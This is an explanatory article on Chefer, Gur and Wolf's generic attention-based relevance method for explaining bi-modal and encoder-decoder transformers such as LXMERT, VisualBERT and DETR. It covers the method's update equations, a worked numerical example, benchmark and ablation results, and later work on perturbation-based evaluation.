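# Hila Chefer's "Generic Attention-model Explainability" for bi-modal and encoder-decoder transformers

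## The problem of explaining models that combine text and images

Generic attention-model explainability is a method for scoring how much each part of a transformer's input contributed to one of its outputs. Transformers are the neural networks behind today's language models and much of computer vision, and some take in both text and images. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) proposed the method with such mixed models in mind, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. All three worked at Tel Aviv University, and Wolf also worked at Facebook AI Research. They posted the paper in March 2021 and published it at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) later that year. A Weizmann Institute of Science seminar notice for a May 2026 talk lists Chefer as a research scientist at Black Forest Labs, and Chefer's web page gives October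 2026 as the start of an assistant professorship at Tel Aviv University.

In one of the paper's examples, a model called LXMERT receives a photograph with the question "did he catch the ball?" and answers yes. The answer alone doesn't show how the model reached it. LXMERT may have used the part of the picture where the ball is, or it may have relied on the wording of the question, since "yes" is often a safe answer to questions of this form. Chefer and colleagues support this concern when they note that the models they tested could still give reasonable answers after every word or every image region was removed.

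A relevance map scores each word of the question and each region of the photograph by its relevance to the answer "yes". High scores for "catch", "ball" and the region around the player's hands would fit the first explanation, while high scores for a patch of grass would count against it. Researchers disagree about whether an ideal map should cover the whole ball and the whole player, or only the few spots that determined the answer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) acknowledged this disagreement in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, a paper on models with a single kind of input, and aimed for good scores on the field's accepted benchmarks instead of settling it.

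### How a transformer mixes its input

A transformer works on tokens, which are units of the input such as word pieces, square patches of an image, or image regions that a separate detector has picked out. Each token has a state, which is a list of numbers, and each layer updates that state using information from other tokens.

To do this, an attention layer computes three things from the states: queries, keys and values. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens available to it. The better the match with some token's key, the more of that token's value goes into the update. In matrix form,

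$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q K^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad O = A V,$$

where $Q$ has one row for each of the $q$ tokens that attend, $K$ and $V$ have one row for each of the $k$ tokens attended to, and $d_h$ is the length of a row. The softmax function turns every row of $A$ into positive weights that add up to one. This table $A$ is the attention map. In the row for "catch", for instance, there might be a weight of 0.7 under "ball", 0.2 under "he" and 0.1 spread over the rest.

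Each layer computes attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. Every head has its own queries, keys and values, so a layer with twelve heads has twelve attention maps, which have to be combined to get a single map. The layer then adds the result to the token's previous state. Because of this addition, called the residual connection, a token carries its earlier content forward regardless of what it takes in from other tokens.

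Models that classify usually have an extra token, written [CLS], that doesn't represent any word or image region. It collects information from the other tokens layer by layer, and the model computes its answer from the token's final state. Explaining the answer therefore requires finding out which tokens contributed to that state.

Tracing a prediction back to the input words and image regions is harder than reading a row of an attention map, because every layer mixes information between positions again. By the last layer, the state at the position of "ball" also contains information from "catch" and "he", and perhaps from the image. A large attention weight on that position therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the word "ball" itself contributed much.

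### Three kinds of attention

Transformers that take two kinds of input differ in where they combine the two, and Chefer and colleagues picked one model to represent each of three designs.

VisualBERT joins the words and image regions into one sequence, with a separator token between them, and uses only self-attention, which is attention among tokens of the same sequence. Each head has one square attention map, which covers attention among words, among regions, and between the two in both directions. A method built for text-only transformers can run on VisualBERT without changes.

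LXMERT has separate self-attention layers for the question and the photograph, connected by co-attention layers, where the queries come from one modality and the keys and values from the other. This produces four kinds of attention map, which Chefer and colleagues write as $A^{tt}$ and $A^{ii}$ for self-attention within text and within image, $A^{ti}$ for the influence of image tokens on text tokens, and $A^{it}$ for the reverse. The co-attention maps are generally not square, since a question and a photograph seldom have the same number of tokens. In LXMERT, [CLS] is the first text token, so the photograph can contribute to "yes" only through co-attention. A method that follows only the text's self-attention would give the photograph no score.

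DETR is an object detection model with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder applies self-attention to the image, and each decoder token represents one object that might be in it. The decoder tokens attend to each other and then to the encoded image, without changing it. DETR can detect several objects in one image, such as two cats and a remote control, and each detection needs its own relevance map.

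### Earlier methods and their faults

The simplest approach is to take the [CLS] row of the last layer's attention map. Course slides from Politecnico di Torino (2026) give this as the baseline, with a plain average over the heads. Chefer and colleagues object that it leaves out all the earlier layers and, even within the last layer, uses only the match between queries and keys and ignores the values. They add that weighting all heads equally distorts the map, citing work by Elena Voita and coauthors showing that some heads matter far more than others.

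Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, brings in the other layers. In the notation of Chefer and colleagues, with block 1 nearest the output and block $B$ nearest the input, it is

$$\hat A^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h A^{(b)}, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A^{(1)} \cdot \hat A^{(2)} \cdots \hat A^{(B)}.$$

$\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over heads, and the identity matrix $I$ accounts for the residual connection. Multiplying the matrices sums over the paths from one token to another. Suppose [CLS] gives the position of "ball" a weight of 0.5 in the last layer, and that position gave "catch" a weight of 0.4 in the layer before. This path contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the score for "catch", and other paths add to the total.

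The product does not depend on which answer is being explained, however, so if a picture contains a dog and a cat, rollout gives the same map for "dog" as for "cat". Attention weights are also never negative, so evidence against an answer raises the relevance scores just as evidence for it does, when the two should cancel out. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention maps as a network of pipes and computes the maximum flow through it. Chefer and colleagues left it out of their comparisons because it was too slow for large tests.

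Gradients relate the attention weights to the model's answer. If $y_t$ is the model's score for class $t$, the gradient $\nabla A = \partial y_t / \partial A$ measures how much that score would change with a small increase in each attention weight. It is positive where more attention would raise the score and negative where more attention would lower it, and it differs from class to class.

Grad-CAM, a popular technique developed for convolutional image networks, multiplies the features of a late layer by the gradients of the class score. It doesn't work well on the final token states of a transformer, because only [CLS] feeds the classifier and the gradient at every other token is zero. The best version that Chefer and colleagues found uses the [CLS] row of the last attention layer instead. This version can produce different maps for different classes, but like raw attention, it uses only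 one layer.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the other end. It assigns a relevance of 1 to the chosen output and hands this amount back through the network, layer by layer, so that the total stays constant. For an ordinary layer with inputs $x_j$ and weights $w_{ji}$, the rule is

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{x_j^+ w_{ji}^+}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'}^+ w_{j'i}^+}\, R_i,$$

where the plus sign sets negative numbers to zero. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit, they receive three quarters and one quarter of its relevance.

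Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) runs into several problems in transformers. Their activation functions can output negative values. Attention multiplies two computed matrices together, which changes the total relevance. Residual connections preserve the total, but the individual shares can become extremely large. When a layer adds 22,026 and −22,025 to get 1, the basic rule assigns them relevances of 22,026 and −22,025. Voita and coauthors had applied LRP to transformers only to rank the attention heads, without propagating relevance back to the input.

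Transformer attribution, the method of the 2020 paper, was the same team's answer to all this. It repairs LRP with a rescaling step that restores the constant total and prevents either side of an addition from receiving more than the whole. It then uses the LRP scores of the attention map, written $R^A$, together with the gradients:

$$\bar A = \mathbb{E}_h\big((\nabla A \odot R^A)^+\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Heads that contributed little to the chosen class now carry little weight in the average, and negative contributions are removed before averaging. As in rollout, the method then adds the identity matrix, multiplies across the layers, and reads the [CLS] row. Because the LRP scores have been multiplied by gradients and cut off at zero, they no longer add up to a fixed total.

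Chefer and colleagues compared the methods on ViT, an image classifier whose tokens are patches of 16 by 16 pixels. In one test, they used 4,276 images with hand-marked objects. They split each map into object and background at its mean value, then measured the share of pixels assigned correctly.

| Method | Attention layers used | Separate map for each class | Pixel accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
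| Raw attention | last | no | 67.84 |
| Rollout | all | no | 73.54 |
| Grad-CAM | last | yes | 64.44 |
| LRP, down to the input | all | hardly | 51.09 |
| LRP, last attention layer only | last | hardly | 76.31 |
| Transformer attribution | all | yes | 79.70 |

The test favours maps that cover an entire object, which is only one possible ideal. Within that limit, the variants the team tested are more informative than the ranking. Using only the last layer, without multiplication across layers, Transformer attribution still reached 78.32%, higher than every competing method in the table. Using all layers, but with plain attention in place of the gradients, it reached 77.66%. So most of the advantage came from how the method weighs attention within a layer, and little came from tracking it across layers. Every variant reported in the paper's ablation kept the LRP scores, so the ablation doesn't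 show whether LRP added anything that gradients and ordinary attention weights could not provide together.

### The two aims of the generic method

Transformer attribution had rules only for self-attention, so it could not be applied to LXMERT or DETR without changes. Chefer and colleagues adapted it by taking the last co-attention map alone and averaging its heads with the formula above. They extended rollout in a similar way, placing the last co-attention map between the rollout results for the two modalities. They later compared the generic method with these adaptations. A poor score for one of them on LXMERT's image regions therefore reflects the adaptation more than the original method's performance on the models it was made for.

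The first aim of the 2021 paper was to close the gap with one set of rules for self-attention, co-attention and encoder-decoder attention, applied at every layer where such attention occurs. Its second aim was to get rid of LRP. Because LRP passes relevance through every operation in the network, it needs a custom implementation of every layer, and anyone who wants to explain a new model has to write one first. The generic method puts the attention map itself where $R^A$ stood:

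$$\bar A = \mathbb{E}_h\big((\nabla A \odot A)^+\big).$$

An ordinary run of the model produces both ingredients. A few hooks, which are short pieces of code that record what passes through the attention layers, can collect them.

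## How relevance is passed through the attention layers

Once the hooks have recorded the attention maps and their gradients, the generic method needs nothing more from the model. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on its input, for example the question "did he catch the ball?" and the photograph, and keep the attention map $A$ of every head.
2. Choose one output score $y_t$, such as the score for "yes", and backpropagate from it to get the gradient $\nabla A$ for every attention map.
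3. Set up the relevance maps with starting values for tokens that haven't exchanged any information yet.
4. Go through the attention layers from the input towards the output. In each layer, combine the heads into one map $\bar A$, and use it to update the relevance maps that the layer affects.
5. Read the row of the token from which the model produces its answer.

The method builds the relevance maps in the same direction as the model's computation, and only the gradients run backwards. LRP instead carries relevance from the output back to the input. Explaining "no" instead of "yes" requires repeating everything from step 2 with the score for "no".

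$R^{tt}$ has a row for the current state of each text token and a column for each original text token. $R^{ti}$ has the same rows, but its columns stand for the image regions. $R^{ii}$ and $R^{it}$ are the counterparts for the image. With the equation numbers of Chefer and colleagues, the starting values are

$$R^{ii} = I^{\,i\times i}, \qquad R^{tt} = I^{\,t\times t}, \tag{1}$$

$$R^{it} = 0^{\,i\times t}, \qquad R^{ti} = 0^{\,t\times i}. \tag{2}$$

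Before the first attention layer, each token contains only its own information, so the same-modality maps start as identity matrices. The cross-modality maps start at zero because no token contains information from the other modality yet.

### Combining the heads

Each layer's heads are reduced to a single map by the formula that replaced LRP:

$$\bar A = \mathbb{E}_h\big((\nabla A \odot A)^+\big). \tag{5}$$

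To see what the product inside the brackets measures, take one head and write out its output for token $i$, which is $O_i = \sum_j A_{ij} V_j$. This is linear in the attention weights, so

$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial O_i} \cdot V_j .$$

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the same expression for a training loss instead of a class score. With a loss, a positive gradient means that more attention would do harm, while with a class score it means that more attention would help the class. Multiplying by the attention weight gives

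$$A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial O_i} \cdot (A_{ij} V_j).$$

The term $A_{ij}V_j$ is what token $j$ contributes to token $i$ in this head, so the product is a first-order estimate of how much the score for "yes" would fall without that contribution. The product also addresses the criticism that raw attention ignores the values, because the gradient depends on $V_j$.

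The estimate is first-order, meaning it treats the rest of the network as linear. The supplement to *LeGrad*, a later paper on explaining vision transformers, expresses this as a Taylor expansion of the score for a small change in the attention map. Deleting a whole message isn't a small change, so the estimate can be off when the network is strongly nonlinear around that point.

Suppose [CLS] attends to "catch" with a weight of 0.6 in one head and 0.4 in another, and the corresponding gradients are +0.5 and −1.0. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.30 and −0.40. Equation 5 sets the negative product to zero and then averages over the two heads, which gives 0.15.

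Together, the two messages lower the score for "yes" by 0.10 to first order, but "catch" still receives positive relevance because each head is clipped separately. Clipping removes evidence against an answer from the map, so that evidence can no longer raise relevance, as it could in rollout, but it also doesn't cancel evidence in favour.

The order of the operations also matters, and two maps labeled as the generic method can differ for this reason alone. InterpretDL, an open-source library for the PaddlePaddle framework, includes a version for models with text and images that follows equation 5. Its versions for ERNIE language models and for ViT instead average the attention weights and the gradients over the heads before multiplying and clipping. In the example, that gives 0.5 × (−0.25), which is negative, so "catch" would get zero instead of 0.15.

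The softmax makes the attention weights in each row add up to one, so a model can't raise one without lowering others. Equation 5 ignores this constraint because it uses the gradient of $A$. Agarwal and colleagues also work out the gradient for the scores that go into the softmax, which compares each token's usefulness with the weighted average of its row. If [CLS] attended only to "catch" and "ball", and both were equally useful to it, shifting attention from one to the other would change nothing, so that gradient would be zero for both. Equation 5 would give both a positive value, because it measures what each token contributed even if another token could have supplied the same thing.

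### Self-attention layers

When the text tokens attend to each other, they exchange everything they already contain. A self-attention layer over $q$ tokens changes two relevance maps:

$$R^{qq} \leftarrow R^{qq} + \bar A \cdot R^{qq}, \tag{6}$$

$$R^{qk} \leftarrow R^{qk} + \bar A \cdot R^{qk}. \tag{7}$$

Here $q$ is the modality the layer works on and $k$ is the other. In equation 6, the first term keeps what each token had before, as the residual connection does in the model. The second term adds what each token received, including what the other tokens had gathered in earlier layers.

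Equation 7 does the same for content from the other modality. Suppose an earlier co-attention layer added information about the player's hands to the state of "catch". When [CLS] attends to "catch", it also receives information about the hands, even though this layer doesn't attend to the photograph.

Equation 6 can be factored as

$$R^{qq} \leftarrow (I + \bar A)\, R^{qq}.$$

Starting from the identity and numbering the blocks as for rollout, with block 1 nearest the output, a stack of self-attention layers gives

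$$R^{qq} = (I + \bar A^{(1)})(I + \bar A^{(2)}) \cdots (I + \bar A^{(B)}).$$

This is rollout with $\bar A$ in place of the plain head average. On a model that uses only self-attention, the method differs from Transformer attribution only in using attention weights rather than LRP scores inside $\bar A$.

Multiplying out the brackets shows how the paths add up. For two layers, the result is

$$I + \bar A^{(1)} + \bar A^{(2)} + \bar A^{(1)}\bar A^{(2)}.$$

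The single maps represent direct messages between tokens, and their product represents messages passed through an intermediate token. If the entries are around 0.1, a direct message has a weight of about 0.1 and a two-step path has a weight of about 0.01, so direct messages dominate unless there are many longer paths.

The balance between direct and two-step paths depends on the scale of the score being explained. If a model's scores were all ten times larger, with the same attention and the same ranking of answers, a direct message that counted for 0.1 and a two-step path that counted for 0.01 would both count for 1. The gradient in each $\bar A$ also includes the effect of all later layers on the answer, and multiplying the layers together counts that effect again. So $R$ is better read as a ranking of tokens than as a division of the score into shares. The scale also depends on the implementation.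 By default, InterpretDL takes the gradient of the raw class score for ERNIE models but of the probability for ViT.

The library also lets users choose the layer at which the updates begin. For ERNIE, the default is layer 11, counting from zero, so in a twelve-layer model the updates cover only the last layer and leave out paths that span more than one layer. For ViT, the default skips the first three layers.

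These updates have no separate term for the feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers and process each token individually. *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reason, which is that only attention and the residual connection change which original tokens a state depends on. The feed-forward layers do influence the gradients, because backpropagation runs through them. But if a feed-forward layer erased most of what "ball" had received from "catch", the relevance map would still keep the full value of the old entry.

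### Co-attention layers

Co-attention needs a separate rule because the tokens attended to have already mixed with others in their own modality. For example, before the question attends to the region showing the ball, that region has mixed with other regions. The relevance map $R^{ii}$ records this mixing, but the entries that record it are small because equation 5 multiplies attention weights by gradients. The identity part of the map, with ones on the diagonal, would outweigh them.

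Chefer and colleagues want a token's own content and the content it gathered through self-attention to count equally. They split off the identity, $\hat R^{qq} = R^{qq} - I$, and rescale each row of what remains:

$$\hat S^{qq}_{m,n} = \sum_{l=1}^{|q|} \hat R^{qq}_{m,l}, \tag{8}$$

$$\bar R^{qq} = \hat R^{qq} / \hat S^{qq} + I. \tag{9}$$

The division is entry by entry. Each row of $\bar R^{qq}$ sums to two, one for the token itself and one for its accumulated relevance. Replacing $q$ with $k$ in the same formulas gives $\bar R^{kk}$.

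Normalizing each row in equation 9 discards its original total. A region with a total of 0.002 and one with a total of 0.2 end up with the same row sum, although by the method's own measure self-attention mattered a hundred times more for the second. The equation is undefined for a row of zeros, so code has to handle that case separately.

Huang and colleagues object that the generic method gives the residual connection and attention fixed, equal weights. In their version, the old relevance map gets a weight $\alpha$ and attention's contribution gets $1-\alpha$. They compute $\alpha$ for each layer by multiplying the token states before and after attention by their gradients and comparing the results.

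With the normalised maps, the updates for a layer where $q$ attends to $k$ are

$$R^{qk} \leftarrow R^{qk} + (\bar R^{qq})^\top \cdot \bar A \cdot \bar R^{kk}, \tag{10}$$

$$R^{qq} \leftarrow R^{qq} + \bar A \cdot R^{kq}. \tag{11}$$

Equation 11 accounts for information that passes from the question to the photograph and back. If the region showing the ball has received information from the word "catch", [CLS] receives some of it when it attends to that region. If the relevance of "catch" to the region is 0.3 and the entry in $\bar A$ for [CLS] attending to the region is 0.2, the equation adds 0.06 to the score for "catch". In the first co-attention layer, the photograph has not yet received anything from the question, so $R^{it}$ is zero and equation 11 adds nothing to $R^{tt}$.

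The right-hand factor in equation 10, $\bar R^{kk}$, is easy to justify because attention to a region also brings in whatever that region gathered from its neighbours, so some of the relevance should spread to them. It is harder to justify transposing $\bar R^{qq}$ on the left. Chefer and colleagues motivate both factors by the fact that the tokens of each modality have already exchanged information, but they don't derive the transpose. The matrix dimensions don't determine it either, because $\bar R^{qq}$ is square and the product is defined with or without the transpose.

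Written out for the [CLS] row and image region $n$, the amount that equation 10 adds is

$$\sum_{m}\sum_{l} \bar R^{tt}_{m,\text{CLS}}\; \bar A^{ti}_{m,l}\; \bar R^{ii}_{l,n}.$$

A word $m$ attends to a region $l$, which contains information from region $n$. Because of the transpose, the first factor measures how much [CLS] contributed to the word $m$, rather than the reverse.

If the [CLS] row should describe what the current state of [CLS] contains, the left factor seems unnecessary in either direction. Earlier exchanges among the words can't have carried image content that only arrives in this layer, and equation 7 accounts for later exchanges. Apart from the weights, the corresponding rule of Huang and colleagues contains only the attention map and the relevance map of the tokens attended to.

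The transpose makes more sense if the row stands for the original token, even where its content has moved to other tokens. Then, when a word that has absorbed part of [CLS] attends to the photograph, that attention should count toward the [CLS] row. Huang and colleagues use a transposed product for this purpose, in a separate map that traces interactions back to the original words and image patches. Equation 10 thus adds a quantity that tracks original tokens to a map that is used in equation 7 as a description of current states. Chefer and colleagues tested a version without the two self-attention factors, but they removed both together, so that test can't isolate the effect of the transpose.

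### A worked example

The following numbers are again invented. The text has two tokens, [CLS] and "catch", and the photograph has two regions, the ball and the player's hands. Each modality has gone through one self-attention layer, and the text now attends to the image for the first time. Rows and columns follow the order just given:

$$\bar A^{tt} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.05 & 0.15 \\ 0.10 & 0.10 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
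\bar A^{ii} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.10 & 0.10 \\ 0.05 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
\bar A^{ti} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.20 & 0.05 \\ 0.10 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 0.15 in the top row of $\bar A^{tt}$ was computed above from two heads. In $\bar A^{ti}$ alone, the [CLS] row has 0.20 for the ball and 0.05 for the hands, so the hands account for 20% of their total.

Equation 6 turns the two same-modality maps into $I + \bar A^{tt}$ and $I + \bar A^{ii}$. Subtracting the identity leaves $\bar A^{tt}$ and $\bar A^{ii}$ again, and every row in them happens to add up to 0.20. Dividing by 0.20 and putting the identity back gives

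$$\bar R^{tt} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.75 \\ 0.50 & 1.50 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
\bar R^{ii} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.50 & 0.50 \\ 0.25 & 1.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Equation 10 then produces

$$R^{ti} = (\bar R^{tt})^\top \bar A^{ti}\, \bar R^{ii}
= \begin{pmatrix} 0.300 & 0.0625 \\ 0.300 & 0.0375 \end{pmatrix} \bar R^{ii}
\approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.466 & 0.259 \\ 0.459 & 0.216 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the [CLS] row, the hands now have 0.259 out of 0.725, or 36%. Their share has risen because the ball region already contained information from the hands, so attention to the ball counts partly as attention to the hands.

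Most of the increase comes from the normalisation. With the unnormalised maps in equation 10, the share would be only 25%. The transpose hardly matters in this case. Without it the share would be 35%, and without the left factor it would be 37.5%. The difference could be larger with other numbers.

If another text self-attention layer had the same $\bar A^{tt}$, equation 7 would raise the [CLS] row to about $[0.558, 0.305]$. Both regions' scores rise because [CLS] now also receives the relevance that "catch" got from the photograph.

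### Rules and rows for each model

The three designs differ in which of these rules they need and in where the finished explanation is found.

| Model | Self-attention | Attention between sequences | Row to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | equation 6 | none | classification token in the joint map |
| LXMERT | equation 6 at first, then 6 and 7 | equations 10 and 11, in both directions | [CLS] in $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ti}$ |
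| DETR | equation 6 in the encoder, 6 and 7 in the decoder | equation 10 | detection $j$ in $R^{de}$ |

VisualBERT has one sequence, so it has one relevance map, $R^{(t+i,\,t+i)}$. The classification token's row contains a score for every word and image region. Some image classifiers have no classification token and instead average the final states of all patches. For those, InterpretDL averages the corresponding rows of the relevance map.

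In LXMERT, the question and the photograph first go through separate self-attention layers, where equation 6 is enough because the cross-modality maps are still zero. Co-attention and self-attention then alternate, and all the rules apply to both modalities. The first row of $R^{tt}$ gives the scores for the words, and the first row of $R^{ti}$ gives those for the image regions. The method must also update $R^{ii}$ and $R^{it}$, which aren't used for the final scores, because equations 10 and 11 use them.

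LXMERT's word and region scores aren't on a common scale. In the worked example, "catch" scores 0.15 in the [CLS] row of $R^{tt}$ and the hands score 0.259 in the [CLS] row of $R^{ti}$. The hands score higher because the normalisation, which affects only the image scores here, raises their score from about 0.08. The maps can rank words against words and regions against regions, but they can't show whether LXMERT relied more on the question or on the photograph.

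DETR has a relevance map $R^{ee}$ for the encoder's image tokens, a map $R^{dd}$ for the decoder tokens, and a map $R^{de}$ between them. The encoder finishes before the decoder starts, so $R^{ee}$ is complete when equation 10 is first applied. The image tokens never attend to the decoder tokens, so there is no $R^{ed}$, and equation 11 has no relevance to add for information passing from the decoder to the encoder and back.

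An attentional pooler is a layer in which one learned query collects information from all image patches. *LeGrad* treats it as a decoder of this kind. The pooler has no residual connection, so its update omits the old $R^{qk}$ from the right-hand side of equation 10.

To explain detection $j$ in DETR, one takes the gradients of its class score and reads row $j$ of $R^{de}$. The row has one score for each position in the encoded image. These scores form a heatmap for that object when arranged in the image's layout.

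## What the tests showed

Chefer and colleagues tested the maps for LXMERT, VisualBERT and ViT by removing parts of the input in order of relevance and recording how each model's accuracy changed. For DETR, they turned the maps into object masks and compared these with outlines drawn by people.

### Removing words and image regions

The perturbation test used 10,000 random samples from the validation set of VQA, a collection of questions about photographs. Chefer and colleagues computed relevance scores for each sample, then gradually removed the tokens of one modality and left the other intact. In the positive test, they removed the most relevant tokens first, so good relevance scores should make accuracy fall quickly. In the negative test, they removed the least relevant tokens first, so accuracy should stay high for longer. They measured the result of each test as the area under the accuracy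 curve, which amounts to the average accuracy over the removal.

| Model and input removed | Test | Better score | Generic method | Transformer attribution | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, image | negative | higher | 63.24 | 61.46 | 61.34 |
| LXMERT, image | positive | lower | 51.10 | 52.75 | 52.82 |
| LXMERT, text | negative | higher | 48.70 | 48.24 | 45.15 |
| LXMERT, text | positive | lower | 21.61 | 21.68 | 24.22 |
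| VisualBERT, image | negative | higher | 68.40 | 68.19 | 67.68 |
| VisualBERT, image | positive | lower | 49.90 | 49.39 | 50.85 |
| VisualBERT, text | negative | higher | 52.79 | 49.68 | 46.99 |
| VisualBERT, text | positive | lower | 31.66 | 33.91 | 36.52 |
| ViT, image | negative | higher | 54.61 | 54.16 | 53.10 |
| ViT, image | positive | lower | 17.32 | 17.03 | 19.64 |

The last column has the best result among raw attention, rollout, Grad-CAM and LRP restricted to the last attention layer. In the ViT rows, the explanations are for the class the model predicted.

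An uninformative ranking would score about the same in both tests, so the gap between the negative and positive scores is a rough measure of how informative a map is. On LXMERT's image regions, the gap is 12.1 points for the generic method, 8.7 for Transformer attribution and only 0.9 for Grad-CAM. On LXMERT's text, the generic method and Transformer attribution are nearly tied, at 27.1 and 26.6. The update rules would lead one to expect this, because the image scores depend on co-attention, for which Transformer attribution had only a makeshift extension, while the text scores depend mostly on equation 6, which both methods use.

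VisualBERT and ViT have only self-attention, so comparing the methods on them isolates the effect of LRP. For VisualBERT's text, plain attention weights do clearly better than Transformer attribution, with a gap of 21.1 points against 15.8. For its image regions, Transformer attribution is slightly ahead, at 18.8 against 18.5. Chefer and colleagues write that their method outperforms all the others on VisualBERT, but that holds for only three of the four tests. On ViT the gaps are 37.3 and 37.1.

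The paper gives no error margins. With 10,000 samples, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Comparing two methods on the same samples is more precise, but a difference of 0.07 on LXMERT's text is still no evidence that either method is better. The differences on LXMERT's images and VisualBERT's text are harder to attribute to chance.

### Object masks from DETR

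DETR had been trained only to name objects and draw boxes around them, not to trace their outlines. Chefer and colleagues ran it on the 5,000 validation images of MSCOCO, a standard object detection benchmark. They kept every detection whose class had a probability above 50% and used its row of $R^{de}$ as a heatmap. They then divided each heatmap into object and background using Otsu's method, which finds the cutoff that best separates a set of values into two groups.

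A mask counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the true outline, measured as the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. Chefer and colleagues lowered the minimum overlap from the usual 0.5 to 0.2, so a mask that covered a fifth of a cat and nothing else would pass. They did this because a mask can't be better than the box it belongs to, and because the thresholding often leaves holes. They also left out small objects, for which DETR's boxes were too poor to produce usable masks. In a footnote, they report that with a stricter minimum the rival methods did only slightly better than chance, and the generic method did two to three times better than chance.

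With these allowances, the generic method reached an average precision of 13.1%, against 7.2% for Transformer attribution, 5.6% for raw attention and 0.1% for rollout. On large objects, the generic method reached 24.6% and Transformer attribution 12.4%. The generic method's lead was smallest in recall on medium-sized objects, where it scored 23.9% and raw attention 21.8%. These scores are low for segmentation, but no explanation method is built for that task. They support the narrower claim that the generic method's heatmaps land on the detected object more often than those of the other methods.

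The method's lead may come partly from using all of the decoder's layers rather than from how it combines them, because the version of Transformer attribution that Chefer and colleagues adapted for DETR uses only the last encoder-decoder map.

### What each part contributes

The ablations in Chefer and colleagues' supplement help distinguish between these explanations. The table shows the results of changing one part of the method at a time, with adapted Transformer attribution for comparison.

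| Version | DETR, average precision | LXMERT image, negative | LXMERT image, positive | LXMERT text, negative | LXMERT text, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full generic method | 13.1 | 63.24 | 51.10 | 48.70 | 21.61 |
| No normalisation | 11.7 | 62.49 | 50.60 | 48.64 | 21.59 |
| No self-attention factors in equation 10 | 11.5 | 62.18 | 50.57 | 48.64 | 21.59 |
| No accumulation | 0.1 | 60.41 | 60.40 | 41.72 | 41.72 |
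| LRP scores in place of attention | not reported | 62.41 | 51.10 | 48.25 | 21.68 |
| Transformer attribution, adapted | 7.2 | 61.46 | 52.75 | 48.24 | 21.68 |

Without the self-attention factors, equation 10 adds each layer's $\bar A$ to a running total. This version still reaches 11.5% on DETR, which accounts for 4.3 of the 5.9 points by which the full method beats Transformer attribution. The self-attention factors, with their transpose and normalised maps, add the remaining 1.6. A version of Transformer attribution that summed over all the decoder layers would have scored much closer to the full method.

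Dropping the normalisation has almost the same effect as dropping the factors altogether, as expected, since without it the diagonal dominates and both factors are close to the identity matrix. On LXMERT's images, both simplifications make the negative score worse and the positive score slightly better (50.60 and 50.57 against 51.10). Chefer and colleagues point out that LXMERT receives only 36 image regions, after a filter removes near-duplicates. The top-ranked region is usually the same with or without the extra terms, and it is often enough on its own to produce the answer.

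Without accumulation, each update replaces the old relevance map instead of adding to it, and the method fails. On LXMERT's text, the positive and negative scores become identical, which suggests that the scores no longer rank the words. But this change is drastic, because it discards both the earlier layers and the term for the residual connection. In the first co-attention layer, it would also erase the text's own map, because equation 11 would replace that map with a product involving $R^{it}$, which is still zero. The result shows that the method needs a running total, but doesn't establish that this particular total is the right one.

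The row with LRP scores shows how much each change contributes to the lead on LXMERT's images. In the negative test, the new update rules account for 0.95 of the 1.78 points, and removing LRP accounts for the other 0.83. In the positive test, the whole improvement comes from the update rules.

### Is removal a fair test?

All of these perturbation scores assume that a model's accuracy falls because it has lost relevant information, but it may also fall because the damaged input is unlike anything in the model's training data. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) raise this objection in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* to the usual tests for image classifiers, which delete pixels, blur them or replace them with an average colour. In their examples, altering randomly chosen pixels can change the prediction even when most of the picture remains visible. When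 the usual tests altered the pixels that a relevance map ranked highest, the classifier sometimes made absurd predictions such as "jigsaw puzzle".

Their alternative is to repaint the relevant area instead of spoiling it. It works as follows:

1. Find the classifier's second most likely class for the image.
2. Mask the 10% to 50% of the image that the relevance map scores highest, in patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
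3. Have the image generator Stable Diffusion fill in the masked patches, with the name of the second class as its prompt.
4. Give the map credit only if the classifier now predicts that second class.

The credit is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the pixels now most relevant to the new class that lie either in the repainted area or in places that already counted towards that class. The weight guards against chance changes elsewhere in the picture, but it comes from the explanation method being tested, so the method has some influence on its own score.

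Cohen and colleagues compared the metrics by measuring how far each one separates real explanation methods from random maps, on a scale from 0 to 1. On ViT, inpainting scored 0.57, replacing pixels with the average colour scored 0.54, and deletion scored 0.19. Blurring did about as well as inpainting. Inpainting had a clearer advantage over blurring and average colour on convolutional networks. On VGG, for example, inpainting scored 0.55, blurring 0.42 and average colour 0.10.

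In a user study, 22 participants gave 656 responses. For each image, they compared a relevance map from the method that the inpainting metric ranked best with one from the method that an older metric ranked higher, and chose the map that better fitted the image and the prediction. They overwhelmingly chose the map from the method that ranked best on the inpainting metric. This is evidence that the map is plausible, but a map can convince people without reflecting how the model reached its answer, so the study can't settle which metric is more faithful.

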